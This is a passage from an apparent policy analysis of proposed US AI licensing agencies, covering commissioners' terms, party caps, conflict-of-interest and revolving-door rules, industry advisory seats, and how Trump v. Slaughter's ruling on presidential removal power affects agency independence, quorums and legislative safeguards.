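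That president could turn a 3–2 majority for one party into a 3–2 majority for the other in one round of appointments. All five experienced commissioners might leave within weeks of each other, perhaps during a difficult license review. The holdover clause would soften this by letting members stay until the Senate confirmed their successors. The terms might also stop ending together if the Senate filled seats at different times, but early resignations wouldn't have this effect because a replacement serves only the rest of the departed member's term.

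The technology trade group CCIA (2023) objected that Warren and Graham's agency could serve the "political whims of the power players of the day." Judging by the terms of office, the objection applies more to Bennet and Welch's bill than to Warren and Graham's. Staggered terms would make a president wait to gain control of the commission, though since *Slaughter* a president can dismiss commissioners instead.

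Congress can stagger the members' terms with two or three lines of statute, and there is hardly any case against it. The strongest objection is that voters who elect a president to change AI policy shouldn't have to wait until the third year of the term, but they could wait even longer if all five seats expired together.

### The director of the licensing office

Under Warren and Graham's bill, an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms would handle licensing. The Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* (2023) called the bill the first proposed legislation to outline licenses for dominant technology firms. Because the office could revoke a license, a company might care more about who runs the office than about any one commissioner.

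Neither Lenhart's article nor the Milken Institute's digest identifies who would head the office or who would appoint that person. If the commissioners appoint the director, they can choose someone they trust and supervise the work, but licensing policy will change when the commission's majority changes. If the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, the commission could have an official it did not choose and does not control.

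The president appoints the National Labor Relations Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, separately from the board members who judge them. President Biden dismissed the general counsel on his first day in office in 2021 and soon put an ally in charge of prosecutions, although Republicans kept their majority on the board until late August. Under the same arrangement, a president could redirect an AI licensing office just as quickly, despite the five commissioners' staggered terms.

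Having the commissioners appoint the director is better for an agency that is supposed to be independent of the president. The statute should require a majority vote and not leave the choice to the chair, who owes that position to the president. It should also let the commissioners review the director's most important decisions, such as refusing to license a frontier model. Otherwise the director could use powers that the Supreme Court might say belong only to a Senate-confirmed official.

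Separating investigation from judgment has some merit, because an official who investigates a company for months may become committed to the case and judge it badly. The labor board divides prosecution from judgment for this reason. But Congress can separate the staff who do these jobs without giving the president another appointment. Bennet and Welch already require this separation for employees who review contested decisions.

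### Party caps and their legal risks

Bennet and Welch's bill would limit each party to the smallest number of seats that makes a majority. The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary*, from Senator Bennet's office, gives that number as three. Such caps go back to the 1880s, when Congress put them on the Civil Service Commission and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first major federal regulatory commission.

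Party caps have become less legally secure. A critic can argue that a cap restricts the president's constitutional power to nominate principal officers by ruling out otherwise qualified people because of their party. *Slaughter* concerned removal, but it helps this argument. If the president must be free to dismiss commissioners to control them, critics can ask why Congress may force the president to appoint political opponents.

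Defenders of a party cap can reasonably point out that Congress creates these offices and has set qualifications for some of them since 1789, when it required the attorney general to be learned in the law. A party cap also leaves the president millions of people to choose from, and the Constitution expressly divides the power to appoint, unlike the power to remove, between the president and the Senate. Even so, a party cap is harder to defend than a skill requirement, because party membership has no obvious connection with the ability to judge an AI system.

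The Supreme Court hasn't directly decided the question. In 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to rule on the Federal Election Commission's party cap because it couldn't tell whether the president would have chosen anyone different without it. The case would be much clearer if a president openly nominated a fourth member of the same party, which would only require a Senate willing to confirm the nominee.

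If a court struck down the cap on commissioners from one party, it would probably leave the rest of the commission intact, so a company could not count on overturning a license refusal by challenging the cap. But without the cap, the president could fill all five seats with allies, so Congress shouldn't treat it as the commission's main protection.

The cap is also weaker than it looks because it limits the majority's seats but doesn't require the president to fill the minority's. After Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, the commission continued with only Republican members. A president can also give a minority seat to an independent who agrees with the White House. By custom, presidents have often accepted names suggested by the other party's Senate leader, but neither the cap nor any other general law requires this.

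Congress can't let its own leaders appoint the agency's commissioners. The Supreme Court ruled that out in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Congressional leaders may appoint people who only study and advise, and Bennet and Welch use this power in their plan for a ten-member panel that would review the commission after at least five years. Each of the four party leaders in Congress would pick two members and the president would pick the other two, so the minority party would be sure of some seats. The panel could recommend abolishing the commission but could not grant or revoke anything.

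A party cap would make an AI commission's views diverse only if the parties disagree about AI. Hawley, a Republican, wants mandatory testing of frontier models, while Sacks, who advises a Republican president, attacked a plan for mandatory assessments. A commission with three Republicans and two Democrats could therefore agree on nearly everything, or split along lines unrelated to party. Congress could address the substance of AI regulation more directly by requiring some members to have particular experience, for example in computer security or biology.

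### Financial ties to the companies

Bennet and Welch's proposal would bar commissioners from holding another job, owning shares in a company that the commission significantly regulates, or having a financial interest in that company's direct and substantial competitors. The ban would extend to a commissioner's spouse, parents, siblings and children. It would apply only where a company has a significant interest in the regulated activities, which the commission would judge from factors such as the company's revenue, the extent of regulation and how the public perceives its business.

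The commission could waive these rules for an employee whose interest in a particular case was minimal, but never for a commissioner. It would have to publish any waiver. Commissioners would also have to stay out of any proceeding in which they had a financial interest.

The wording largely follows the FCC's statute but extends the restrictions to relatives, including the ban on working for a regulated company, which could exclude good candidates. A professor with no investments couldn't become a commissioner if her brother were an engineer at Google, even if his work were unrelated to the commission's cases, and she has no power to make him resign. Many frontier AI researchers have married colleagues or have friends and family in the field, so the rule would shrink an already small pool of candidates. For siblings and adult children, it would be enough to require disclosure and withdrawal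 from cases involving the relative's employer. A spouse's stock is different because couples usually share their money.

A new official can sell Microsoft stock in a day, but employees of private AI companies can often sell their shares only when the company permits it. A statute could give new officials a few months to sell and bar them from the company's cases until they do. Federal tax law already lets officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell, so divesting needn't be prohibitively expensive.

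The bill does not limit what commissioners do after they leave. General federal law permanently bars them from representing a company in a specific matter they handled in government, and usually bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for one year. Neither rule stops a commissioner from taking a well-paid job at the company a week after leaving and advising colleagues who lobby the agency. Officials negotiating for a job must stay out of decisions that affect the prospective employer, but a commissioner who hopes for such a job can try to impress the company long before negotiations begin.

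The revolving door is familiar at agencies that supporters of licensing admire. Scott Gottlieb left as head of the FDA in April 2019 and joined the board of the drug company Pfizer less than three months later. Senator Warren wrote to ask him to resign from the board. In AI, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon went to work for Anthropic. There is no reason to think either did anyone a favor in office. But Kelly's institute had no power to block the release of a model, and a similar move from a licensing agency would look much worse if the agency had just approved one of the new employer's models.

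Presidents have sometimes imposed longer restrictions through ethics pledges, but a president can also lift them. Trump released his first administration's officials from their pledge as he left office in January 2021. A licensing statute should contain its own limit, as the Center for AI Policy's model bill did with its three-year ban on lobbying.

The FRONTIER Act concentrates on outside auditors' conflicts of interest. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, Commerce would set minimum technical qualifications for auditors and require auditors to be institutionally independent of the developer they assess. The under secretary would also write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding disclosures. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report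 each year on whether the auditing industry remained independent of AI developers.

The yearly report is a good idea because the office writing it would be outside the department that licenses the auditors, and the president doesn't control that office. The report would be better if it also covered the under secretary's office, because a careful audit by someone with no ties to OpenAI is wasted if the official who reads it hopes to work at the company.

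### Volunteers and gifts

Bennet and Welch's bill is much looser about volunteers. The commission could recruit unpaid software engineers, computer scientists and other experts to look for violations. They would not count as federal employees, or even as "special" government employees, a category that includes many part-time advisers, so the main criminal law on conflicts of interest would not apply to them. The bill's own ban covers only commissioners, employees and their families. The commission could write rules of conduct for volunteers but would not have to.

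As a result, an engineer at Meta could spend evenings helping the commission look for violations at Google. The clause appears to come from the FCC's statute, which lets volunteers listen for misuse of amateur radio frequencies. A radio hobbyist has little to gain from reporting another, but an engineer who owns stock in a rival of the reported company could gain a lot, and might also learn something about how the commission investigates companies.

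The bill is more careful with a separate pilot program, which would give outside academics and experts access to platform data only if they were vetted, nonprofit and financially disinterested. The commission would have fewer volunteers if they had to pass a similar test, but it could still use academics, retired engineers and employees of companies outside the industry.

The commission could also accept gifts of money, property and services if they came without conditions. It would have to write rules against gifts that create, or appear to create, a conflict of interest. Any reasonable version of those rules would forbid gifts from companies the commission regulates. An AI agency would still be tempted to accept them, because testing frontier models takes expensive computing that a cloud company could donate at little cost to itself. Without the donation, the agency might have to test fewer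 models.

Donations from foundations are harder to judge. In 2023 Politico reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Supporters could reasonably say that Congress got expertise it badly needed, while opponents could say that a donor with a strong view of AI risk and a stake in one of the companies was choosing who advised the government. An agency with the power to refuse licenses would do better to decline such money, or at least to publish every gift with the donor's relevant investments.

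### Seats for the industry

Both platform bills would also give companies a formal role in advising the commission, with a third of the seats on its advisory bodies. Warren and Graham's advisory boards would have 15 members each, five of them from industry. Bennet and Welch's Code Council, which would draft codes and technical standards, would have 18 members. Six would represent digital platforms, with at least three of those six representing the most important platforms. Another six would come from public-interest groups and universities, and the other six would be technical experts.

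The other twelve members of the Code Council would have to meet conflict-of-interest rules much like those for the commission's staff, with published waivers for minimal interests. The rules for the council's leadership favor the companies more. A platform representative and a member from the public-interest group would always hold the top two positions, with the two groups swapping every year, so industry would chair the council every second year and a technical expert could never chair it.

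With a third of the votes, the platforms could not control the council on their own. Assuming a recommendation needs a simple majority and everyone votes, they would need four allies to pass one and three to block one. If they failed, they could send the commission a minority view. Blocking a recommendation might only delay the commissioners, who could write rules without the council.

The industry's influence would probably exceed its share of the seats. Companies can pay staff to draft proposals and prepare for monthly meetings, while the bill provides no pay for council members. A professor who teaches full-time will often have to start from the companies' draft. Company representatives also know what their unreleased systems can do, and the other members have few ways to check what the representatives tell them. Congress could pay the independent members and give the council its own technical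 staff, which would probably improve the balance more than removing one or two industry seats.

The companies' conflicting interests also help. If Google proposed a standard that suited only its own models, Meta would object and could explain the problem better than most academics. This helps less when every large company wants the same thing, such as a cheap test or a long deadline. On an AI council, the leading developers might also agree on a standard that startups could hardly afford to meet.

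Leaving companies out of the discussion would be a mistake, because a rule on securing model weights could be useless if nobody who had run a frontier data center had read the draft. The council's meetings would be public, and the bill requires it to publish a factual record with the comments it receives. If a company's representative claims that a test is impossible, outsiders can at least see the claim and dispute it, which they couldn't do if the claim were made in a private meeting with a commissioner.

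### Hiring people who know the technology

An agency that relies on companies for knowledge may be captured by them even if none of its officials owns their stock. Bennet and Welch's bill would pay commissioners on the SEC's scale, which is higher than the scale for most federal workers. The commission's engineers would get ordinary civil-service pay, which is capped below $200,000 in 2026. Frontier laboratories pay good researchers several times as much. Under the bill, the commission would favor applicants with technical backgrounds, but that preference would not itself attract them, and the commission could depend on volunteers and platform representatives to answer its hardest questions.

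The June discussion draft of the FRONTIER Act would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but the July bill dropped that authority. Under the House Science Committee amendment, a separate bill to write CAISI into law would require a qualified director, but the commerce secretary would decide who was qualified.

Higher pay is easier to defend than weaker conflict rules. It costs the public money, but a few hundred experts at $400,000 each would cost far less than a single large training run at a frontier laboratory. Weak rules also do harm, which the public can't see until a decision goes wrong. Higher pay wouldn't match what the best researchers earn in industry, but it could attract people who care about the work and need to afford a house in Washington.

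Congress should also treat past and future employers differently. A former OpenAI engineer who has sold her stock may still sympathize with old colleagues, but she has no financial stake in whether the company gets a license. She also knows which tests the company could pass without being safe, and the agency needs that knowledge. Keeping her out for three years, as the Center for AI Policy proposed for senior officials, would make much of it obsolete. Barring her from cases involving her old employer for one year seems enough.

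A commissioner who hopes to join OpenAI later has a reason to please it in every vote, even if OpenAI never makes an offer. The rules after leaving should therefore be stricter than those before joining. A two-year ban on working for any company the commissioner had licensed, with part of the government salary paid during that time, would deter some good candidates. That loss would be acceptable if the ban covered only the commissioners and the few officials who decide on licenses, not every engineer who runs a test.

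## When the president could remove the agency's leaders

Staggered terms delay a new president's control of an agency only if the president has to let commissioners finish them. Under Warren and Graham's bill, the president could remove a commissioner "only for neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Bennet and Welch's bill has no removal clause, and the officials in charge under the Commerce and Energy bills would serve at will. These differences have mattered much less since the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president can dismiss members of the FTC for any reason. The Court's reasoning would cover almost any agency able to license AI.

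### What the bills provide

Warren and Graham's clause restricts removal slightly more than the FTC's, which also lets the president remove a member for "inefficiency". The National Labor Relations Board's statute omits that ground too. The omission could have protected a commissioner who spent a year on every license application, since she might be inefficient without neglecting her duty. A commissioner who studied the test results carefully but wrongly concluded that a dangerous model was safe would have been neither idle nor acting in bad faith, so the president would have had to keep her.

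Bennet and Welch's proposal doesn't say when the president could remove the agency's leaders, but such silence once did not always mean he could fire them at will. In 1953 President Eisenhower dismissed Myron Wiener from the War Claims Commission, which compensated prisoners of war and internees, because he wanted his own people there. Although the commission's statute had no removal clause, the Supreme Court held the dismissal unlawful in *Wiener v. United States* (1958). It reasoned that Congress had wanted the members to judge each claim on its merits, which they could hardly do if they feared for their jobs.

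Lawyers made the same assumption about other commissions. Justice Neil Gorsuch points out in his *Slaughter* concurrence that the SEC and the Federal Election Commission have no removal clause either, and that this rarely weakened their independence in practice. The FCC's statute, which Bennet and Welch largely followed, also lacks one. In 2023 the two senators could reasonably have hoped that courts would protect the commissioners from removal anyway.

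It was already doubtful that courts would infer removal protection for Bennet and Welch's commission. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court said it generally presumes that an agency head serves at the president's pleasure unless a statute provides otherwise. Their commission would also write rules and investigate companies, whereas the commission in *Wiener* only decided claims. The commissioners' five-year terms wouldn't help much, since in 1897 the Court let a president dismiss a federal district attorney before his four-year term had ended.

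The president could dismiss the energy secretary directly, but might not be able to do the same with the FRONTIER Act's under secretary. Under the July version, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and by an old rule the power to appoint includes the power to dismiss unless a statute says otherwise. A president who wanted the under secretary gone might therefore have to ask the commerce secretary to do it, and replace the commerce secretary if the request was refused. President Nixon had to do something like this in 1973 to remove the Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss Cox, and the public outcry did Nixon lasting damage.

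The November revision, with its Senate-confirmed official, would remove this small obstacle, since the president could presumably dismiss him or her directly.

### The law before 2026

The Constitution provides for appointing and impeaching officers but doesn't specify who else may dismiss them. The Supreme Court first dealt with the question at length in *Myers v. United States* (1926), after President Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president can't execute the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who act for him.

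Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, without citing any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and concluded that its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

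The Court began to narrow the exception in 2010, when it struck down the removal protection for the board that oversees company auditors because the board's members had two layers of protection. The SEC could remove them only for cause, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove the SEC's members only for cause. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) then struck down protection for an agency with a single head, and *Collins* did the same for the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

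The remedy suggested in the lead opinion in *Seila Law* was to turn the bureau into a commission with several members. Warren and Graham chose that structure in 2023, following the justices' most recent advice at the time, which held for six years.

### Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair on the first day, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. In March he dismissed the other two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities but did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because *Humphrey's Executor* concerned the same agency and the same removal clause.

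The Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. In his view, other officers only help the president do this, so the power they use belongs to the president, who can answer to voters for what they do only if he can remove them. Roberts also cited the First Congress, which created the first departments in 1789 on the understanding that the president could remove their heads.

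He then asked whether FTC commissioners exercise executive power. They write rules with the force of law, decide cases against companies in-house, and sue in federal court. He called all three functions executive and abandoned the "quasi" categories of 1935. An agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, except that it might still cover a body with no executive power.

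Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that Congress creates these offices and may set reasonable conditions on them, since the Constitution is silent. In her account, the debate of 1789 was about whether the president needed the Senate's consent to remove an officer, and it did not settle whether Congress could limit the reasons for removal. The First Congress also put the chief justice and the vice president on a commission that managed the national debt, although the president could fire neither from his main job. Congress had been protecting commissioners since 1887, with the agreement of presidents from both parties.

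Sotomayor's argument about 1789 seems stronger than Roberts's. Roberts replies that Congress can't limit a power the Constitution gives the president, but they disagree about whether the Constitution gives him the power in that form. Still, Roberts's position has six votes, which matters more than the history to anyone drafting an AI bill.

Her predictions about the consequences are also hard to rebut. A president can defeat the purpose of a party cap by dismissing everyone from the other party, end any fixed term early, and reduce a commission to its chair. The FTC had only two members when she wrote. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had been left with one in 2025, after Trump dismissed its three Democrats and one of its two Republicans later left.

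Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the power it gives the president. Congress gave commissions broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, perhaps because it believed the president wouldn't control them. Those powers remain, he wrote, and "they have just been reassigned to the President". A company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second agency and prosecution by a third. Congress granted the powers by simple majority, but a president would probably veto a bill to take them back, and overriding the veto would require two-thirds of both houses.

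Congress is in a better position with AI because it hasn't delegated the powers yet. It can decide how much power to delegate, knowing that the president will control whoever receives it.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling left open whether the president can directly dismiss inferior officers whom a department head appointed, and whether Congress can still limit the reasons for dismissing them. The Court had upheld such limits in 1886 and 1988. In *Slaughter*, it also left open the status of judges on specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the justices didn't decide what happens to rules and penalties that protected commissioners had already issued.

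### Could an AI agency use the Federal Reserve's exception?

On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her lawsuit over her removal continues. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage applications before taking office. The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor only "for cause". The Court ruled for Cook because she hadn't received notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It didn't decide whether the allegations were true or would be good enough cause.

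The administration had not challenged the clause itself, but the Court upheld it after Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that it was unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private stockholders chose the First Bank's directors, and the president could remove only five of the Second Bank's 25. The majority concluded that the founding generation wanted to keep monetary policy away from politics and that the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

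Roberts wrote that any change to the Federal Reserve's scheme "must come from Congress, not the courts", as quoted in Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026). Congress also wrote the FTC's protection, so the cases differ only in the history of the two banks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who was in the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the rulings.

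According to the Congressional Research Service, courts may now look for a founding-era counterpart before they allow removal protection at other agencies. A useful counterpart to an AI licensing agency would be hard to find. The early government licensed private activity, but the president controlled the officials responsible. Under a 1790 law, traders needed a license to trade with Native American tribes and had to follow the president's rules. That same year, Congress put the secretary of state, the secretary of war and the attorney general in charge of patent decisions.

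An advocate could draw a more general comparison with banking. The founders insulated banking because even the suspicion of political manipulation would do harm, and people might similarly stop trusting AI licenses if they suspected the White House of selling them. The Court said that the banking tradition could adapt to modern conditions. But many agencies could make this argument, including those that license nuclear reactors or recall dangerous toys, so accepting it for AI would leave *Slaughter* with little effect. The five-justice *Cook* majority included all three *Slaughter* dissenters, so only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh supported both the rule and the exception.

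Copying the central bank's form wouldn't help either. Aipolis's proposed commission has the Federal Reserve's seven seats and fourteen-year terms, but the Court looked to the institution's function and history. The Federal Reserve also has unusual features, such as twelve regional banks that the Court described as privately owned. Congress could give AI licensing to the Federal Reserve itself, but that would be unwise because it probably wouldn't protect AI licensing and might weaken the protection for monetary policy. Sotomayor had already asked whether the exception survives when Congress adds functions unlike those of the early banks.

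### What the ruling means for licensing

A licensing agency would do all three things that made the FTC's members executive officers. It would write rules on how much risk is acceptable in a model, decide whether a particular company had met them, and sue companies that released models without permission. Refusing a license is also about the most direct power an agency has over a private party. Courts would therefore very probably strike down Warren and Graham's removal clause. They might once have read a similar clause into Bennet and Welch's bill, but they would have no reason to do so now.

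*Slaughter* was only about the FTC, and lower courts will consider other agencies one at a time, so some uncertainty remains. But early signs suggest that making an agency more judicial would not protect its leaders from removal. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court had already let the president remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly hears federal employees' appeals. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a former member's case.

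If the Court struck down the clause protecting commissioners from removal, the agency would normally survive. In earlier cases the Court struck down only the invalid protection and kept the rest of the statute, an approach Roberts described with approval. A company that was refused a license also couldn't count on overturning the refusal because the clause was invalid. Under *Collins*, it would have to show that the clause made a difference, for instance because the president had wanted to dismiss a commissioner and believed he couldn't.

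Congress might relax other safeguards because it expects the removal clause to hold, and then a court might strike the clause down, leaving a powerful agency under the president's control. To guard against this, the statute could include a fallback, such as requiring a larger majority of the agency's leaders to grant a license if the clause is struck down. Congress included a fallback in its 1985 deficit-reduction law and needed it the next year, when the Supreme Court struck down the law's main procedure.

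Congress could also restrict the president's ability to remove experts who have no power over companies. Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work, and he contrasted the power to sue people with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An institute that tested models by agreement with developers and published its findings could probably have a director whom the president may remove only for cause. Protecting the director would be legally riskier if testing were compulsory. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would fine developers that deployed a model without taking part in testing, which looks a lot like executing a mandate against a private party.

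### The case for letting the president dismiss them

Some people will think the Court has helped Congress. A for-cause clause protects good commissioners from bad presidents, but it is just as effective at stopping a good president from removing a bad commissioner. A commissioner could carelessly or stubbornly misjudge a dangerous model without neglecting her duties or taking a bribe. If her colleagues agreed with her, the public would have to live with her judgment until her term ended, however many people it had put at risk. The best evidence about AI can change within months, so it is very useful to be able to replace someone who is wrong.

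An agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics. Roberts argued that insulation tends to make an agency more dependent on Congress, and cited Kagan's own 2001 article for the point. In practice, the agency would often depend on the members of a few committees, whom most voters can't vote for and whom AI companies can lobby at modest cost. A president has a national electorate and more to lose from a disaster. Humphrey himself is a weak example of neutral expertise. Gorsuch describes him as a party loyalist with connections to lumber interests that the FTC had investigated.

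Voters also have a claim to decide how much danger to accept for cures or military strength. If a candidate won an election by promising to stop the release of a certain kind of model, it would be hard to explain to voters why three commissioners from the previous administration could keep approving such models for two more years.

These arguments are persuasive about general policy but much less so about individual licenses. Voters choose a president every four years based on issues from taxes to war, so they can hardly punish one improper approval, especially if the evidence is secret. A president in a second term won't face them again. At-will removal also influences commissioners who are never dismissed. A commissioner who has seen a colleague lose her job over one company's application will know how the president wants the next one decided, and this pressure leaves no record for voters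 to judge.

Sotomayor adds that presidents had plenty of influence over the old commissions. They chose the chair, shaped the budget and filled seats as terms ended, and the FTC's policies changed noticeably from one administration to the next. This slower control seems about right for an AI agency, because a newly elected president could change the rules but not decide a pending application. The Court has ruled out this arrangement, though Congress can still try to approximate it by other means.

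### Five commissioners and a quorum

Dismissing commissioners is most useful to a president if those who remain can still act. Under both platform bills, they need a quorum of three of the five commissioners to do so.

Suppose the president's party holds three of the agency's five seats, and the president dismisses the two members from the other party. The remaining three are a quorum and can grant or revoke licenses. They could already outvote the other two, but now nobody is left to write a dissent, question the staff or tell Congress what happened.

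If the president takes office when the other party has the 3–2 majority, dismissals could cut the wait for control from months or years to an afternoon. Removing two of the three opponents would give the president's party a 2–1 majority and leave exactly enough members for a quorum, without any action by the Senate.

If a quorum counts only members who take part, the lone opponent can still stop the commission from acting by staying away. The president can then dismiss her too, but that leaves two members, too few for the commission to act.

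Raising the quorum to four would prevent one party from acting alone, because no party can hold more than three of the five seats. But it would also make the agency easier to shut down, since a president could halt it by dismissing any two members, as the table shows.

| Seats (president's party–others) | President dismisses | Left | Quorum of three | Quorum of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | Two opponents | 3–0 | President's party acts alone | Commission halts |
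| 2–3 | One opponent | 2–2 | Can act, but may tie | Can act, but may tie |
| 2–3 | Two opponents | 2–1 | President's party wins if the third member takes part | Commission halts |
| 2–3 | Three opponents | 2–0 | Commission halts | Commission halts |

The National Labor Relations Board lacked a quorum for most of 2025 after Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox, when two of its five seats were already empty. The two remaining members could not lawfully decide cases on their own. In 2010, the Supreme Court ruled that an earlier board had no power to issue the almost 600 decisions it had made with only two members.

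If the law requires a license before release, a halt in the commission's work blocks every new model, as a tied vote does. OpenAI and Google would then press the president to fill the seats, and that prospect is a fairly strong deterrent to dismissing commissioners. If companies may instead release models unless the commission objects, a president who wants no regulation can get it by dismissing two commissioners. Even when the law requires a license first, a halted commission couldn't revoke the license of a model already in use.

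A higher quorum would constrain the president less under Warren and Graham's bill because the bill allows acting commissioners for up to 210 days. If the bill were amended to require a quorum of four, a president could still dismiss two opponents, name two acting commissioners the next day, and have a full commission again without Senate approval. A cap on members from one party wouldn't help much, since the president could pick friendly independents. Any licenses the acting commissioners granted would remain valid after they left.

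Congress could close this gap by counting only Senate-confirmed members toward the quorum, or by barring acting appointments to seats the president has emptied. It should also set the quorum in the statute as a fixed number. The FTC's own rules define a quorum as a majority of the members in office, so the agency can keep working however few are left.

Shortly before it lost its quorum in 2017, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sensibly gave its staff extra authority so that routine work could continue. An AI commission could use the same method to hand licensing decisions to a friendly staff director before the president dismissed the minority. To prevent this, the statute could also let staff handle paperwork and inspections but reserve every grant, refusal and revocation of a license for the members.

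### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service lists several other ways for Congress to respond, including supermajority votes, Senate consent, procedural requirements and taking back delegated power. It notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for agencies. None of these measures would stop a president from dismissing a commissioner, but they can make a dismissal less useful.

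Supermajority votes look the most promising. If a license needed four votes, a suspension needed three, and the quorum stayed at three, a president who dismissed two opponents would be left with a commission that could take a dangerous model off the market but couldn't approve a new one. A quorum of four would be worse, because the same dismissals would block both suspensions and approvals. Congress would have to require four votes rather than four-fifths of the sitting members, since three remaining allies could otherwise approve a license by voting unanimously.

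Requiring four of five votes to approve a license would let any two commissioners block a model that the other three thought safe. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes from six members, often deadlocks along party lines. Two members of an AI commission might also hold up one company's license to win a concession on something else. Because the rule wouldn't cover suspensions, a president could still have a disfavored company's license suspended. But courts are a better check on suspensions than on improper approvals, so approvals need the safeguard more. Someone who feared political punishment more than dangerous models would require four votes for suspensions as well.

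A president might argue that a supermajority rule combined with a party cap gives his opponents at the agency a veto over executive power. He could still dismiss all of them, so the rule does not limit his power to remove them. But the party cap has its own legal problems, and without it the president could appoint four allies, and the supermajority rule would do little to protect the agency's independence.

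Requiring Senate consent for a replacement can discourage the president from dismissing a commissioner, provided the president can't fill the seat with an acting member. Senators who approved of the dismissed commissioner can demand promises from the next nominee or refuse to confirm anyone. This protects commissioners mostly when the other party controls the Senate. The consent requirement can also hurt the agency. In 2011, 44 Republican senators announced that they would block any nominee to run the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress changed its structure, and the Senate didn't confirm a director until 2013. AI companies that disliked licensing would have good reason to encourage senators to block nominees in the same way.

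Procedural duties impose little burden and are fairly likely to survive a legal challenge. Congress could require commissioners to publish the test results and their reasons before a license takes effect. Suppose the president dismissed the commissioners after they refused a license, and a week later their replacements granted it with no new evidence. The new commissioners would find it hard to explain the reversal convincingly, and a judge might set the license aside if someone had the right to sue.

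A duty to explain the dismissals themselves is weaker. Presidents must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse inside an agency. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A federal judge found that he broke the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have given notice and dismissed them again.

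Protecting officials below the commissioners would be more experimental. Congress could let the commission appoint a chief of testing and remove that person only for cause. *Slaughter* may help here, because the auditors' board lost its protection in 2010 for having two layers of protection, and a commission whose members serve at will leaves only one. But before 2026 the Court had described its exception for inferior officers as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking authority. A chief of testing who reports what a model can do might qualify, but the head of a licensing office, who decides whether a company may sell it, probably wouldn't. Sotomayor doubts that the exception will survive the majority's reasoning.

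The scientists who run the tests also need protection, and they are losing some of it. Civil-service law ordinarily makes it hard to dismiss them unless their jobs involve making policy. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands of positions into that exception, at both departments and independent agencies. An AI statute could state that testing a model is not a policymaking job.

A specialized court could hear companies' appeals, since the Supreme Court hasn't ruled out tenure protection for judges like those of the Tax Court. Regular federal judges would be a safer choice because they have life tenure, but Congress can't have them issue the licenses. Congress once let a court in Washington revise radio licensing decisions as the court thought best, and in 1930 the Supreme Court treated that as administrative work rather than judging. Judges can check whether an agency followed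 the law and had evidence for its decision, but only after the agency has made one.

The most reliable substitute for protection from removal is to give the agency less to decide. If Congress banned by statute the release of any model that can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, and specified how to test for that, a commissioner loyal to the president would have little room to help a favored company. Narrow powers would also limit the damage Gorsuch fears, because a commission that could consider only a few catastrophic dangers would have fewer excuses to punish a company for its politics.

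Congress would find it difficult to get the tests right and keep them up to date as the technology changed. It could let the commission add tests at any time but require an act of Congress to drop one. The rules could then cover new dangers as they emerged, but obsolete tests would accumulate and companies would have to keep passing them.

An expiry date would help with the other problem Gorsuch raised. If the licensing power lapsed after five years unless Congress renewed it, a Congress that disliked how the president had used the power could take it back by not renewing it, without needing two-thirds of both houses. The power would also lapse if AI companies persuaded Congress to do nothing.

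## How the agency would be paid for

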